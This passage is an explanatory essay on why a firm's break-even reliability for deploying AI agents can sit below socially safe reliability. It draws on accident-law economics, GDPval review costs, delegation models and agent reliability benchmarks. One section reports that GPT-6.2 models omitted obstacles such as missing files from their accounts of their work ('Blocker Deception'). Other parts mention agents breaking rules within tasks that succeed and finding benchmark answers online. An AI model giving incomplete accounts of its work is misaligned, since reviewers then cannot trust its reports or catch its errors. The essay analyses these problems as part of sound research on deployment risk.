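# Why the break-even reliability for commercial AI deployment can sit below safe reliability

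## The two thresholds and the costs that set them

A company that gives a task to an AI system instead of a person saves money on each task and loses some on each mistake, so it can profit from a system that is well short of perfect. Other people may also lose from those mistakes, such as a customer, a patient, or someone whose data leaks. When the company doesn't bear those losses, the lowest reliability at which it breaks even can be far below the lowest reliability at which society as a whole does. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1970s, mostly in work on accident law, which examines how much risk a driver or factory owner will take when strangers bear part of the harm.

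Customer refunds are a convenient first example. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced in *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) that AI agents on its call-centre platform could look up an order and process a refund without human intervention. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions as well as producing text.) Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, describes an update that lets the agent handle the whole case. The agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item was sent, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the sum exceeds the company's pre-approved refund limit or the case needs human judgment. The limit caps the company's loss from one mistaken refund, but it doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects.

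Suppose a retailer is deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its refunds. The retailer is the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The developer, which built the underlying model, may be a different company. The system's reliability, r, is the share of refund requests it completes without an error that matters. Refusing a valid claim or sending money to the wrong account counts as such an error, but a clumsy apology does not.

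The retailer's cost per error, F, is the sum of rework, lost custom and expected liability for an average error. Rework is the work staff do to redo or repair a request once somebody notices the error. Expected liability is the chance that a harm leads to a paid claim, times the amount paid. Its size depends on the law. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, argues that companies should be held to what their chatbots promise, because letting them disclaim those promises would make cheap automation "a liability shield".

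### The firm's rule

A human employee costs the retailer c_H per request and has reliability r_H. Counting mistakes, each request costs c_H + (1 − r_H)F. The agent costs c_A per request, so with mistakes it comes to c_A + (1 − r)F. The retailer does at least as well with the agent when

c_A + (1 − r)F ≤ c_H + (1 − r_H)F.

Write S for the saving per request, c_H − c_A. The condition then reduces to (r_H − r)F ≤ S, or

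r ≥ r_H − S/F.

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, which equals the human's reliability minus the extra errors per request whose cost the saving will cover.

Suppose the human costs $30 per request and gets 99% right, and the agent costs $10. An average error costs the retailer $100, half in rework and half in expected liability, assuming no lost custom for simplicity. The saving is $20, so S/F is 0.20 and break-even reliability is 99% minus 20%, or 79%. At that reliability, the agent costs $10 plus 21% of $100, or $31 per request including errors, the same as the human's $30 plus 1% of $100. The retailer would therefore be no worse off with the agent even if its error rate were 21% rather than the human's 1%.

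The $10 has to include everything the retailer spends to run the agent, including set-up. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) spreads the fixed cost of an AI system over the number of times an organisation uses it, so a retailer with more refunds to process has a lower c_A. The paper's rule for assigning a task to AI is a more general version of the retailer's. An organisation chooses whichever option costs less after adjusting for its own exposure to unreliability, compliance trouble and damage to its reputation.

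Another part of the $10 is review, meaning any check on the agent's output before it takes effect. Since c_A includes review, r has to be the reliability after review, and a model's raw score can be a poor guide to both. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen agent systems on clinical audits, which use patient records to answer questions such as whether a kidney injury followed a scan. Two of the systems scored 72.8% and 72.5% when they worked alone. To qualify at 76% reliability with human help, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A retailer choosing between two such agents would face quite different values of c_A at the same r.

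The rule also assumes that the firm knows its own F. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, seems to have misjudged its F. Fortune (2025) quoted its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in its automated customer service and that this had lowered quality. If the retailer thought errors cost it $60 when they cost $100, it would put break-even at about 66%. It might then deploy a 70% system and lose an average of $9 per request.

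### Counting everyone's losses

Suppose that an average error also does $2,000 of harm to people outside the firm. That is high for a mail-order shirt but more plausible for a cancelled holiday, where a wrongly refused refund leaves a family short for the rent. The figures are invented, and what matters is how far the social cost of an error exceeds the firm's. The social cost per error, D, is the $50 of rework plus the $2,000 of harm, or $2,050. D excludes the retailer's $50 of expected liability because that payment moves money from the retailer to the person harmed, whose loss is already in the $2,000.

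With D in place of F, the same derivation gives safe reliability:

r ≥ r_H − S/D.

In the example that is 0.99 − 20/2,050, or about 98.02%. The gap between the thresholds is a little over 19 percentage points.

This way of counting comes from the economics of accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines the social aim as maximizing the benefit of an activity minus the cost of precautions and the expected harm. If someone always pays in full for the harm they cause, their own payoff equals this social one, so they choose the socially best amount of the activity and the best precautions. Someone who owes nothing after taking reasonable care will take that care but do too much of the activity, because each further round costs them only the precautions. A retailer that switches on a refund agent is choosing how much of a risky activity to do. If the retailer paid for all the harm,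 F would equal D and the two thresholds would be the same.

Harvard's *Legal Theory* gives an older, simpler example, in which an $80 device that catches sparks would prevent a 1% chance of a fire that would cost a neighbour $10,000. The expected loss from the fire is $100, so the device is worth buying, but an owner who will not have to pay for the fire does not buy it.

Between 79% and 98.02% reliability, the retailer gains from deploying the agent, but the combined effect on the retailer and the people harmed by errors is a loss. At 90%, for example, the agent makes ninety more errors per thousand requests than human staff would. The retailer saves $20,000 in running costs and spends $9,000 on the extra errors, so it comes out $11,000 ahead. The people affected by those errors suffer $180,000 of extra harm and recover $4,500 through claims. The combined loss is $164,500, even though the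 retailer has calculated its own gain correctly.

A firm's caution is not good evidence that it is outside this band. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI at the risk of cyber breaches, where customers and partners bear part of the cost of a breach. In this model, a firm can deploy less AI than it would if breaches never happened, but still more than is best for society.

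The same split can occur within an organisation. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. In their main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Delegating can then benefit the worker and harm the institution, even if nobody is biased or makes a misjudgment. So if a retailer's staff decide when to rely on the agent, their break-even reliability may govern its use instead of the retailer's.

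### What moves the thresholds

The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the rest of the refund example alone.

| Change | Break-even reliability | Safe reliability | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.00% | 98.02% | 19.02 |
| Agent costs $5, not $10 | 74.00% | 97.78% | 23.78 |
| Agent costs $20, not $10 | 89.00% | 98.51% | 9.51 |
| Expected liability doubles to $100 | 85.67% | 98.02% | 12.36 |
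| Rework doubles to $100 | 85.67% | 98.05% | 12.38 |
| Harm to others doubles to $4,000, liability unchanged | 79.00% | 98.51% | 19.51 |
| Human reliability is 95%, not 99% | 75.00% | 94.02% | 19.02 |

A cheaper agent lowers safe reliability because the saving frees labour and money for other uses, and this gain to society can offset a little more harm. But it lowers break-even reliability far more. Each extra dollar of saving takes 1/F off break-even, a full percentage point here, and 1/D off safe reliability, about a twentieth of a point. The gap equals S(1/F − 1/D), so it grows in proportion to the saving as long as F is below D. Falling AI prices can therefore make unsafe deployments profitable even though no system has become less reliable. For example, an agent with 75% reliability loses the retailer money at $10 a request but is profitable at $5.

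AI prices may not fall. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer-service case, which is more than many offshore human agents cost, as vendors stop subsidising prices and harder cases use more computing. If the saving from using AI shrinks to zero, both thresholds equal the human's reliability. If the saving turns negative, the break-even threshold rises above the safe one.

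Delegation also changes abruptly at the threshold. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker's payoff is a linear function of the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in ability can switch it from one to the other. Likewise, under the retailer's rule, as long as all refunds are alike, an agent with 78.9% reliability handles none of them and one with 79.1% handles them all.

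*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, August 2025) gives a threshold of much the same form. A user should prefer an agent to a chat tool when the agent's reliability is at least R_chat + K/C, where R_chat is the chat tool's reliability, K is the agent's extra cost in time and friction, and C is the average cost of a failure. Replacing the chat tool with the human and K with −S gives the retailer's formula. The paper's formula has a single failure cost and doesn't count harm to outsiders separately, so it gives one threshold, while the refund case has two.

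Alpay and Alpay conclude that costlier failures lower the threshold and favour agents sooner. That is right only when K is positive, meaning the agent costs more to run and is worth using only if it fails less. For the retailer, K is −$20, so costlier failures raise the threshold. They also advise a firm unsure of its failure costs to use a low estimate for safety, but in the refund case a low estimate is reckless, as the $60 error above showed.

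### The human baseline

Both thresholds are set relative to human reliability, r_H, and a change in r_H moves both by the same amount. The retailer will compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the job, possibly a hurried contractor who gets 95% right. An agent at 94.02% would then count as safe, though it would fail if compared with better staff.

Sometimes no human would otherwise do the task. For example, a retailer might have an agent search old orders for customers who never claimed a refund they were owed. The alternative is to do nothing, which causes no errors, so r_H becomes 100% and S becomes the value of the service minus its running cost.

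The formulas also assume that an AI error and a human error cost the same on average. If the costs differ, safe reliability becomes 1 − [S + (1 − r_H)D_H]/D_A, where D_H and D_A are the social costs of a human error and an AI error. If a human error costs society $2,050 and an AI error costs $4,100, safe reliability rises to 99.01%. The agent would then have to fail slightly less often than the person it replaces, even though it is $20 cheaper.

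### Three meanings of "safe"

So far, "safe" has meant that the savings cover the extra harm, whoever suffers it. Many people would mean something else by the word. At 98.02% reliability, the agent makes about 198 errors in ten thousand requests, compared with 100 for the human staff, and a customer might reasonably refuse to call that safe.

A stricter definition of safety requires the system to be no worse than a human. If their errors cost the same, the safety threshold is 99%, and the gap between it and break-even widens to S/F, or 20 percentage points. The saving doesn't affect this safety threshold, so a cheaper agent lowers only the break-even reliability.

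"Safe" can also mean that risk stays below a fixed limit, regardless of how much the system saves or how often people err. A regulator, standards body or insurer will often set this limit, rather than the deploying firm. Chatrath and colleagues' method takes a target reliability and, optionally, a tolerance for severe losses as given, then finds the cheapest form of human oversight that meets them. The gap between break-even and safe reliability then depends on the target. At a target of 99.9%, the gap in the refund case is 20.9 points, and the human staff would also fall short. At 76%, the target in the clinical-audit study, the limit would be three points below the retailer's break-even and so would not constrain the retailer.

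From here on, "safe reliability" means the reliability at which deployment is worth its harm, except where the text names a fixed limit. This definition suits the question of whether firms deploy too early because it is lenient. It counts the firm's saving in full, so when AI is cheaper than a human (and errors are again equally costly), it never requires more than human reliability. Any gap between break-even and safe reliability under this definition is therefore wider under the test that AI be no worse than a human.

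The serious objection to this test is that it adds the retailer's gains to its customers' losses as if they belonged to one person. If an agent handles ten thousand requests at exactly 98.02% reliability, the retailer gains about $190,000, while the people hurt by the agent's errors lose about $190,000 after compensation. The sum is zero, so the system passes. Lower prices might return some of the gain to customers in general, but few of them will be the ones who were refused refunds.

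Economists of accident law have long known that their measure leaves this out. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, Guido Calabresi, a founder of the field, proposed in 1970 that its aim should be to minimise the social costs of accidents "apart from the requirement for justice". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if thorough checking of AI agents' work is expensive, safety may become a luxury good, and users with less money will have to rely on unverified work and carry more of the risk. It proposes guaranteeing every user a minimum reliability. This fixed limit on risk can rule out systems that pass the cost test. If the minimum were 99%, the retailer could not use its 98.02% agent, however much money it saved.

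## Checking and redoing: what a failed task costs the firm

In the refund example, rework cost the retailer $50 per error, and the agent's $10 included any review. OpenAI has published measurements of both costs in professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For 220 of these, experts in the same occupation compared an AI model's unlabelled work with a human professional's.

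### Try, review, redo

An appendix to the paper works out when trying a model first saves time or money. A professional gives the task to the model, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The calculation needs four quantities:

- H is the cost of the professional doing the task, on average $361 or 404 minutes.
- R is the cost of reviewing the model's output, on average $86 or 109 minutes.
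- M is the cost of running the model. For GPT-5, the paper's ratios imply about 76 cents and four and a half minutes.
- w is the win rate, the share of tasks on which the experts preferred the model's work.

The professional always bears M and R, and bears H as well when the model fails. The expected cost is therefore

M + R + (1 − w)H.

Without the model the cost is H, so one attempt pays when M + R + (1 − w)H < H. Subtracting (1 − w)H from both sides and dividing by H gives

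w > (M + R)/H.

For GPT-5, the break-even success rate is about 24% measured in money and 28% measured in time. The model can fail roughly three times in four and still be worth trying, because a failed attempt wastes less than two hours and a success saves almost five.

The table gives the paper's results as ratios. A ratio of 2x would mean that, with the model, the professional finishes twice as fast or at half the cost.

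| Model | Win rate | Speed with no review | Speed with one attempt, then redo | Cost saving with one attempt, then redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.90x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.13x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.18x |

GPT-4o slowed its users down, o4-mini roughly broke even, and GPT-5 saved its users about a tenth of their working time. These results are out of date, because the models are from 2024 and 2025 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a much later model as the state of the art in professional work.

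The formula works for any win rate, though. With GPT-5's running time and an 80% win rate, a professional would work 2.1 times as fast. Even a 100% win rate would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because the 109 minutes of review remain. Review takes up 30% of the total time at GPT-5's actual win rate and 56% at an 80% win rate. As models improve, review becomes most of the firm's remaining cost, and the firm has more reason to skip it.

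Some of the paper's simplifications make the model look worse than it is. The calculation leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's work, and the chance that this work is also bad. It also assumes that someone must redo the task whenever the model loses a comparison, although the experts who later rated GPT-5's losing outputs most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. More importantly for safety, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the analysis doesn't capture "the cost of catastrophic mistakes", which in some fields can far exceed the cost of the task.

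### When review misses errors

A break-even success rate of 24% is harmless if review catches every error. When the model produces a bad draft, the firm spends some time reviewing it and a day redoing the work, and nobody outside the firm sees the draft. The reviewed work is as reliable as the professional's own, however often the model fails. Because the firm bears the whole cost of each failure, its break-even success rate is also society's.

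Review does not catch every error. In the GDPval study, experts comparing two versions of the same work agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement was about style and layout, so the figure does not measure missed errors. But a reviewer in a firm has a harder job. There is usually no finished human version to compare with, since producing one would defeat the purpose of using AI.

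What an error costs the firm therefore depends on whether the firm catches it. If it does, it pays to redo the work. If it doesn't, the error takes effect, and the firm bears only what it later loses through claims, repairs and lost business, while other people bear the rest of the harm.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of GPT-5's failures. The model fails 61 of every hundred tasks, so about six failures get through. Per task, the firm pays $0.76 for the model, $86 for review and an average of $198 for redoing caught failures, or about $285 in all, before any consequences of the missed failures. If reviewers caught every failure, the total would be $307. Each missed failure initially appears to save the firm $361 because nobody redoes the work.

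The firm's cheapest option depends on L, its average cost per missed error. If L is below about $520, it is cheapest to use the output without review. Between $520 and about $1,250, it is cheapest to review the output. Above that, it is cheapest to leave the task to the professional. The same cut-offs apply to society if L stands for the average total harm per missed error.

If the average missed error costs the firm $300 but does $3,000 of harm in all, the firm will use the output unreviewed and save about $177 per task. Counting everyone's losses, each task costs about $1,470 more than if the professional had done it. Careful review would still miss errors in about six tasks out of a hundred. Averaged over all tasks, those errors would do $183 of harm per task and bring the total cost to $468, compared with $361 for the professional. These figures assume, as the GDPval calculation does,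 that the professional makes no errors.

### How much review people choose

Reviewers can also choose how hard to look. In the model of Huang and colleagues, an employee who delegates a task to AI picks a level of review effort, s, between 0 and 1. A detection function, φ(s), gives the share of the AI's errors that this effort catches. With no effort it is zero. It rises with s, but each further unit of effort adds less, because the obvious errors turn up first. One form the paper uses is

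φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs),

where α is the employee's skill at spotting errors. Review has a cost, which in the paper's example simply equals s.

If the employee catches an error, they redo the task by hand. Writing p_a for the AI's success rate and p_w for the employee's, the chance that a delegated task ends well is

p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

With an AI that costs nothing to run, the employee's cost is s + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w, where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand. The employee chooses s by weighing that cost against their own stake in success.

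In the paper's example, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the employee on 75%. As given earlier, the stakes are 14 units for the employee and 26 for the institution. The institution also counts 30% of the employee's costs as its own. The table shows the calculation for an employee with C_w = 2.

| How the employee does the task | Review effort | AI errors caught | Tasks done right | Employee's payoff | Institution's payoff |
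|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | none | none | 75.0% | 2.50 | 6.90 |
| Delegates, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65.0% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates, α = 0.2 | 0.23 | 8% | 67.2% | 3.12 | 5.38 |
| Delegates, α = 0.5 | 0.72 | 42% | 76.0% | 3.63 | 7.46 |
| Delegates, α = 1 | 0.72 | 59% | 80.5% | 4.14 | 8.59 |

This employee gains by delegating at every level of skill, but the institution gains only if the employee is good at spotting errors. At α = 0.1, reviewing the AI's work isn't worth the employee's effort, so every AI error gets through.

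In the model, review effort declines gradually as checking skill, α, falls, reaching zero at an α of about 0.17, but the switch between doing the task by hand and delegating it is abrupt. A faster employee, who needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand, does everything by hand when α is just below 0.352. When α is just above 0.352, the same employee delegates everything, puts in 0.75 units of review effort and catches 35% of the AI's errors. This slight improvement in checking skill lowers the share of tasks done right from 75% to 74.1%, and the institution's payoff from 7.2 to 7.0.

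A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose the faster employee is a poor checker, with α = 0.1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the employee still works by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the employee hands every task to the AI and reviews nothing. The share of tasks done right falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution's payoff drops to 6.2.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert panel on 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone matched it on 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician matched it on 39.5% and took about two-thirds as long. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and fixed fewer than half of those. There were only 38 cases, so the clinician's results with and without the AI differ by just two cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way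 to estimate the model's quantities from data, and it supports little more than that.

Evidence on how often people check is also indirect. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may well have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT, so the remaining two-thirds did not necessarily go unreviewed.

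An employer who can observe how much effort employees put into reviewing delegated work can pay them for that effort. In the model, this reward makes employees check the work over a wider range of skill and shrinks the range in which delegation harms the institution. But the employer has a reason to reward review only when it guards against errors that would harm the employer.

### Retries and long tasks

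A professional can ask the model to retry a failed task instead of redoing it by hand. If every attempt has the same chance of success, w, retrying until one succeeds costs (M + R)/w on average. That is less than H exactly when w > (M + R)/H, so retrying leaves the break-even point unchanged, but it increases the gain above that point and the loss below it. In the GDPval figures, retrying raises GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12x to 1.39x and lowers GPT-4o's from 0.87x to 0.46x. At 0.46x, a job that takes under seven hours by hand takes nearly fifteen hours of attempts and reviews.

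Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the model, since a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and review faster with practice. But the assumption of equal chances can also overestimate it. A 39% win rate might mean that the model can do 39% of tasks and will always fail at the others, in which case retrying those would only add review costs.

Retries also let more errors through. If reviewers catch 90% of failures, letting GPT-5 try once and having a human redo rejected work leaves about six bad results per hundred tasks. Retrying with GPT-5 until the reviewer accepts a result leaves about fourteen, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad result to pass.

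Longer tasks fail more often because they have more steps at which something can go wrong. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) studied a multinational's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases averaging 6.3 recorded events each. About one case in a hundred has more than 24 events. If an agent got each step right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, it would complete a six-step case correctly 74% of the time and a 24-step case only 29% of the time.

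A firm can respond by reviewing some steps and leaving others alone. Pal and Bhattacharya's rule passes a step to a person if the records contain too few precedents for it, if past practice varied too much, or if too much money is at stake. Their cost per case is

c_A × (all steps) + (c_H − c_A) × (steps passed to a person) + λ × (errors on the agent's own steps),

where c_A is the cost of a step the agent takes alone, c_H is the higher cost of a step that goes to a person, and λ is a penalty for each error the agent makes unsupervised. Passing fewer steps to people saves on staff and lets more errors through. The firm sets λ, and if it counts only its own losses it will leave more steps unreviewed than it would if it counted everyone's.

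In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler description of long tasks, in which an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. If h is the half-life and t is the time a human would need for the task, the agent succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h) and needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. The cost of having a human do the task grows only in proportion to t.

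Suppose an attempt and its review together cost a fixed share, a, of what the human would cost. By the threshold above, the agent is worth trying when 2^(−t/h) > a, or

t < h × log₂(1/a).

With GPT-5's share of 28% in the GDPval study, the longest task worth trying is about 1.8 half-lives long. Halving the cost of an attempt, including review, raises that limit by only one half-life, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit, so a more reliable agent is usually worth more than a cheaper one on long tasks.

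Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the data Ord had used and found that the failure rate may fall as a task goes on. An agent that has survived the early stages would then be less likely to fail in the next hour. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where a κ of 1 gives Ord's formula and a smaller κ means the failure rate falls faster. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models of the time and about 0.37 for humans. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

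The revision matters mainly for tasks much longer than the half-life. On a task eight half-lives long, Ord's formula gives a 0.4% chance of success and 256 expected attempts. Setting κ to 0.7 raises the chance to 5.1% and cuts the expected attempts to about 20. But the longest task worth trying rises only from 1.8 to 2.4 half-lives, so retrying a task of eight half-lives still loses money. The estimates of κ are least certain for very long tasks, where there are few measurements.

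Splitting a task helps under either formula. By Ord's formula, a task two half-lives long needs four attempts on average. If the task is split into four equal pieces, each piece needs about 1.4 attempts, and the total cost falls by nearly two-thirds. With κ at 0.7, the saving is about half, because every piece begins with the riskier early stage. The end of each piece is also a natural point for review. Splitting works only if somebody can tell whether a piece is right before the rest exists, which is easier for a software component than for a research plan.

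These calculations assume that someone recognises every failure. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on a long task and a reviewer catches 90% of failures. In a thousand attempts, the reviewer accepts 50 correct results and 95 wrong ones, so roughly two-thirds of the accepted results are wrong. The firm stops when a result is accepted, which takes about seven attempts on average, instead of the twenty needed for a correct one. Its accounts therefore show the work costing about a third of what a correct result costs. A firm that relied on those accounts would think long tasks had become profitable at the lengths where its review was failing.

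The half-life, h in the formulas above, is growing quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures it as a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At that pace h grows eightfold in a year, and so does the longest task worth delegating, if the cost of an attempt and its review stays the same share of the human's cost.

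That last condition is doubtful for work that needs judgment. Training has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. METR's update adds more open-ended tasks, and models do worse on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Judging such designs takes an expert. The longest horizons thus come from work in which failures are easiest to recognise. A firm that applies them to strategy or legal advice is likely to overestimate both the agent's success rate and its own ability to catch mistakes.

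### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents fail at many tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some spent as much as $23,000. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

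The GDPval formula helps explain why this can make sense. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, an attempt saves time as long as giving instructions and reviewing the result take less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. Researchers who can run a test suite on the agent's code may need far less time. When an attempt fails inside a laboratory, the laboratory itself usually bears most of the loss, provided somebody notices the failure.

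In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. The time spent on these interventions is also part of the cost of review. The September success rates leave out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could not determine. Failures are hardest to recognise on those tasks, so the published rates are least informative about the errors most likely to go unnoticed.

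Review gets harder still when an agent's account of its work is incomplete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

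If an agent reports that a file was missing, the reviewer knows that the result is incomplete. If the agent doesn't report it, the reviewer has to check the inputs as well as the answer. Suppose this extra checking raises the time for instructions and review on the three-hour task from 40 minutes to 90. At a 46% success rate, an attempt that used to save 43 minutes on average now loses seven. The researcher can go back to doing the task by hand, or keep the shorter review and let more errors through.

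## Why a success rate does not show how dangerous the failures are

The calculations so far give every error the same average cost, which can obscure rare, very expensive failures. Suppose a firm is choosing between two agents to manage its customers' files. Each completes 95% of its tasks and saves $20 a task compared with an employee whose few mistakes cost almost nothing. All of the first agent's failures are formatting errors that cost $5 to fix. Most of the second agent's failures are also formatting errors, but one in a hundred destroys data worth $200,000, which brings its average cost to about $2,000 per failure.

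On average, failures cost 25 cents per task with the clumsy agent and about $100 with the destructive one. Counting everyone's losses, the clumsy agent gains nearly $20 per task and the destructive agent loses about $80. The destructive agent would need a 99% success rate for its saving to cover the harm.

The firm usually measures the share of test tasks that succeed, which is 95% for both agents. Reading through the failures probably wouldn't reveal the difference either. In a test of 200 tasks, each agent fails about ten times, and there is a 90% chance that the destructive agent loses no data. Even after a thousand tasks of real work, there is a 61% chance that it has destroyed nothing. A firm that had seen no data loss would estimate that a failure costs $5 and see little reason to pay for review. Whether the first deletion changes its mind depends on how much of the $200,000 it has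 to pay.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure what a success rate leaves out. They divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated it as more than average performance.

| Dimension | Question | How the study measures it |
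|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time it does a task? | Outcomes, actions and computing use over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded requests, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Confidence compared with actual success |
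| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad are the results? | Share of tasks with a violation, and the severity of those violations |

Rabanser and colleagues call the share of successful tasks "accuracy" and use "reliability" for a score based on these dimensions. We call that score the Princeton score to distinguish it from r.

Each measure describes something that accuracy misses. Consistency of outcomes, for example, is calculated as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A firm can manage consistent failure more easily than intermittent failure because it can learn which tasks to give to a person.

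The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, cancellations and booking changes. The study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, and introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

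Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but the Princeton score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The latest results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while the Princeton score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The final version of the study corrected the consistency formula, which had given a score of zero to every task with mixed results. It also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including through copies posted online.

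A firm could save money by checking only the outputs an agent is unsure about, if the agent's confidence separates good work from bad. The tracker scores this ability on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, so a firm using it would have to check nearly everything or choose outputs almost at random.

### Fewer violations, and why they stay out of the average

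Rabanser and colleagues report that recent leading models commit markedly fewer safety violations than older ones, and that most of the remaining violations are of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations on τ-bench, and these would hurt the retailer in the refund example.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can break rules at different rates. Three agents on the tracker have accuracies between 79% and 80%, but they broke a rule in about 1%, 3% and 6% of tasks. An agent can also break a rule in a task that succeeds. For example, an airline agent might change the right customer's booking without first verifying who is calling. A measure of completed tasks counts that as a success, even though skipping that check could let an impostor change the booking.

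The Princeton score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves safety out. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it because safety violations are "inherently a *tail phenomenon*", meaning that a few extreme cases matter most. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so better results elsewhere cannot offset any deterioration in safety.

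Even a separate safety score can miss a rare disaster. The study's score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If every formatting error counted as low severity and every deletion as high, the clumsy agent would score 0.9875 and the destructive agent 0.9871, though the destructive agent's failures cost 400 times as much. The weights treat a deletion as only four times as bad as a formatting error. A firm that knows what its data is worth should replace them with its own figures.

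The study has other limits. It used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge the violations and their severity, and GPT-4o's mistakes can make the safety results wrong. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the results. The study used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do at work, and left out deliberate attacks. It also predates the leading models of late 2026.

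The nature of failures may stop mattering once they are rare enough. With a 99.9% success rate and the same mix of failures, the destructive agent's failures would cost an average of $2 a task, well below the $20 it saves. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this principle in *New Paper*, but they think high-stakes work without supervision would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They acknowledge that a straight line through their early results would reach a perfect score in three years.

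The objection holds only if the mix of failures stays the same. A firm that sees its agent succeed more often may give it wider access, such as permission to edit live records. There would then be fewer failures, but each could do more damage.

### Severity ratings for professional work

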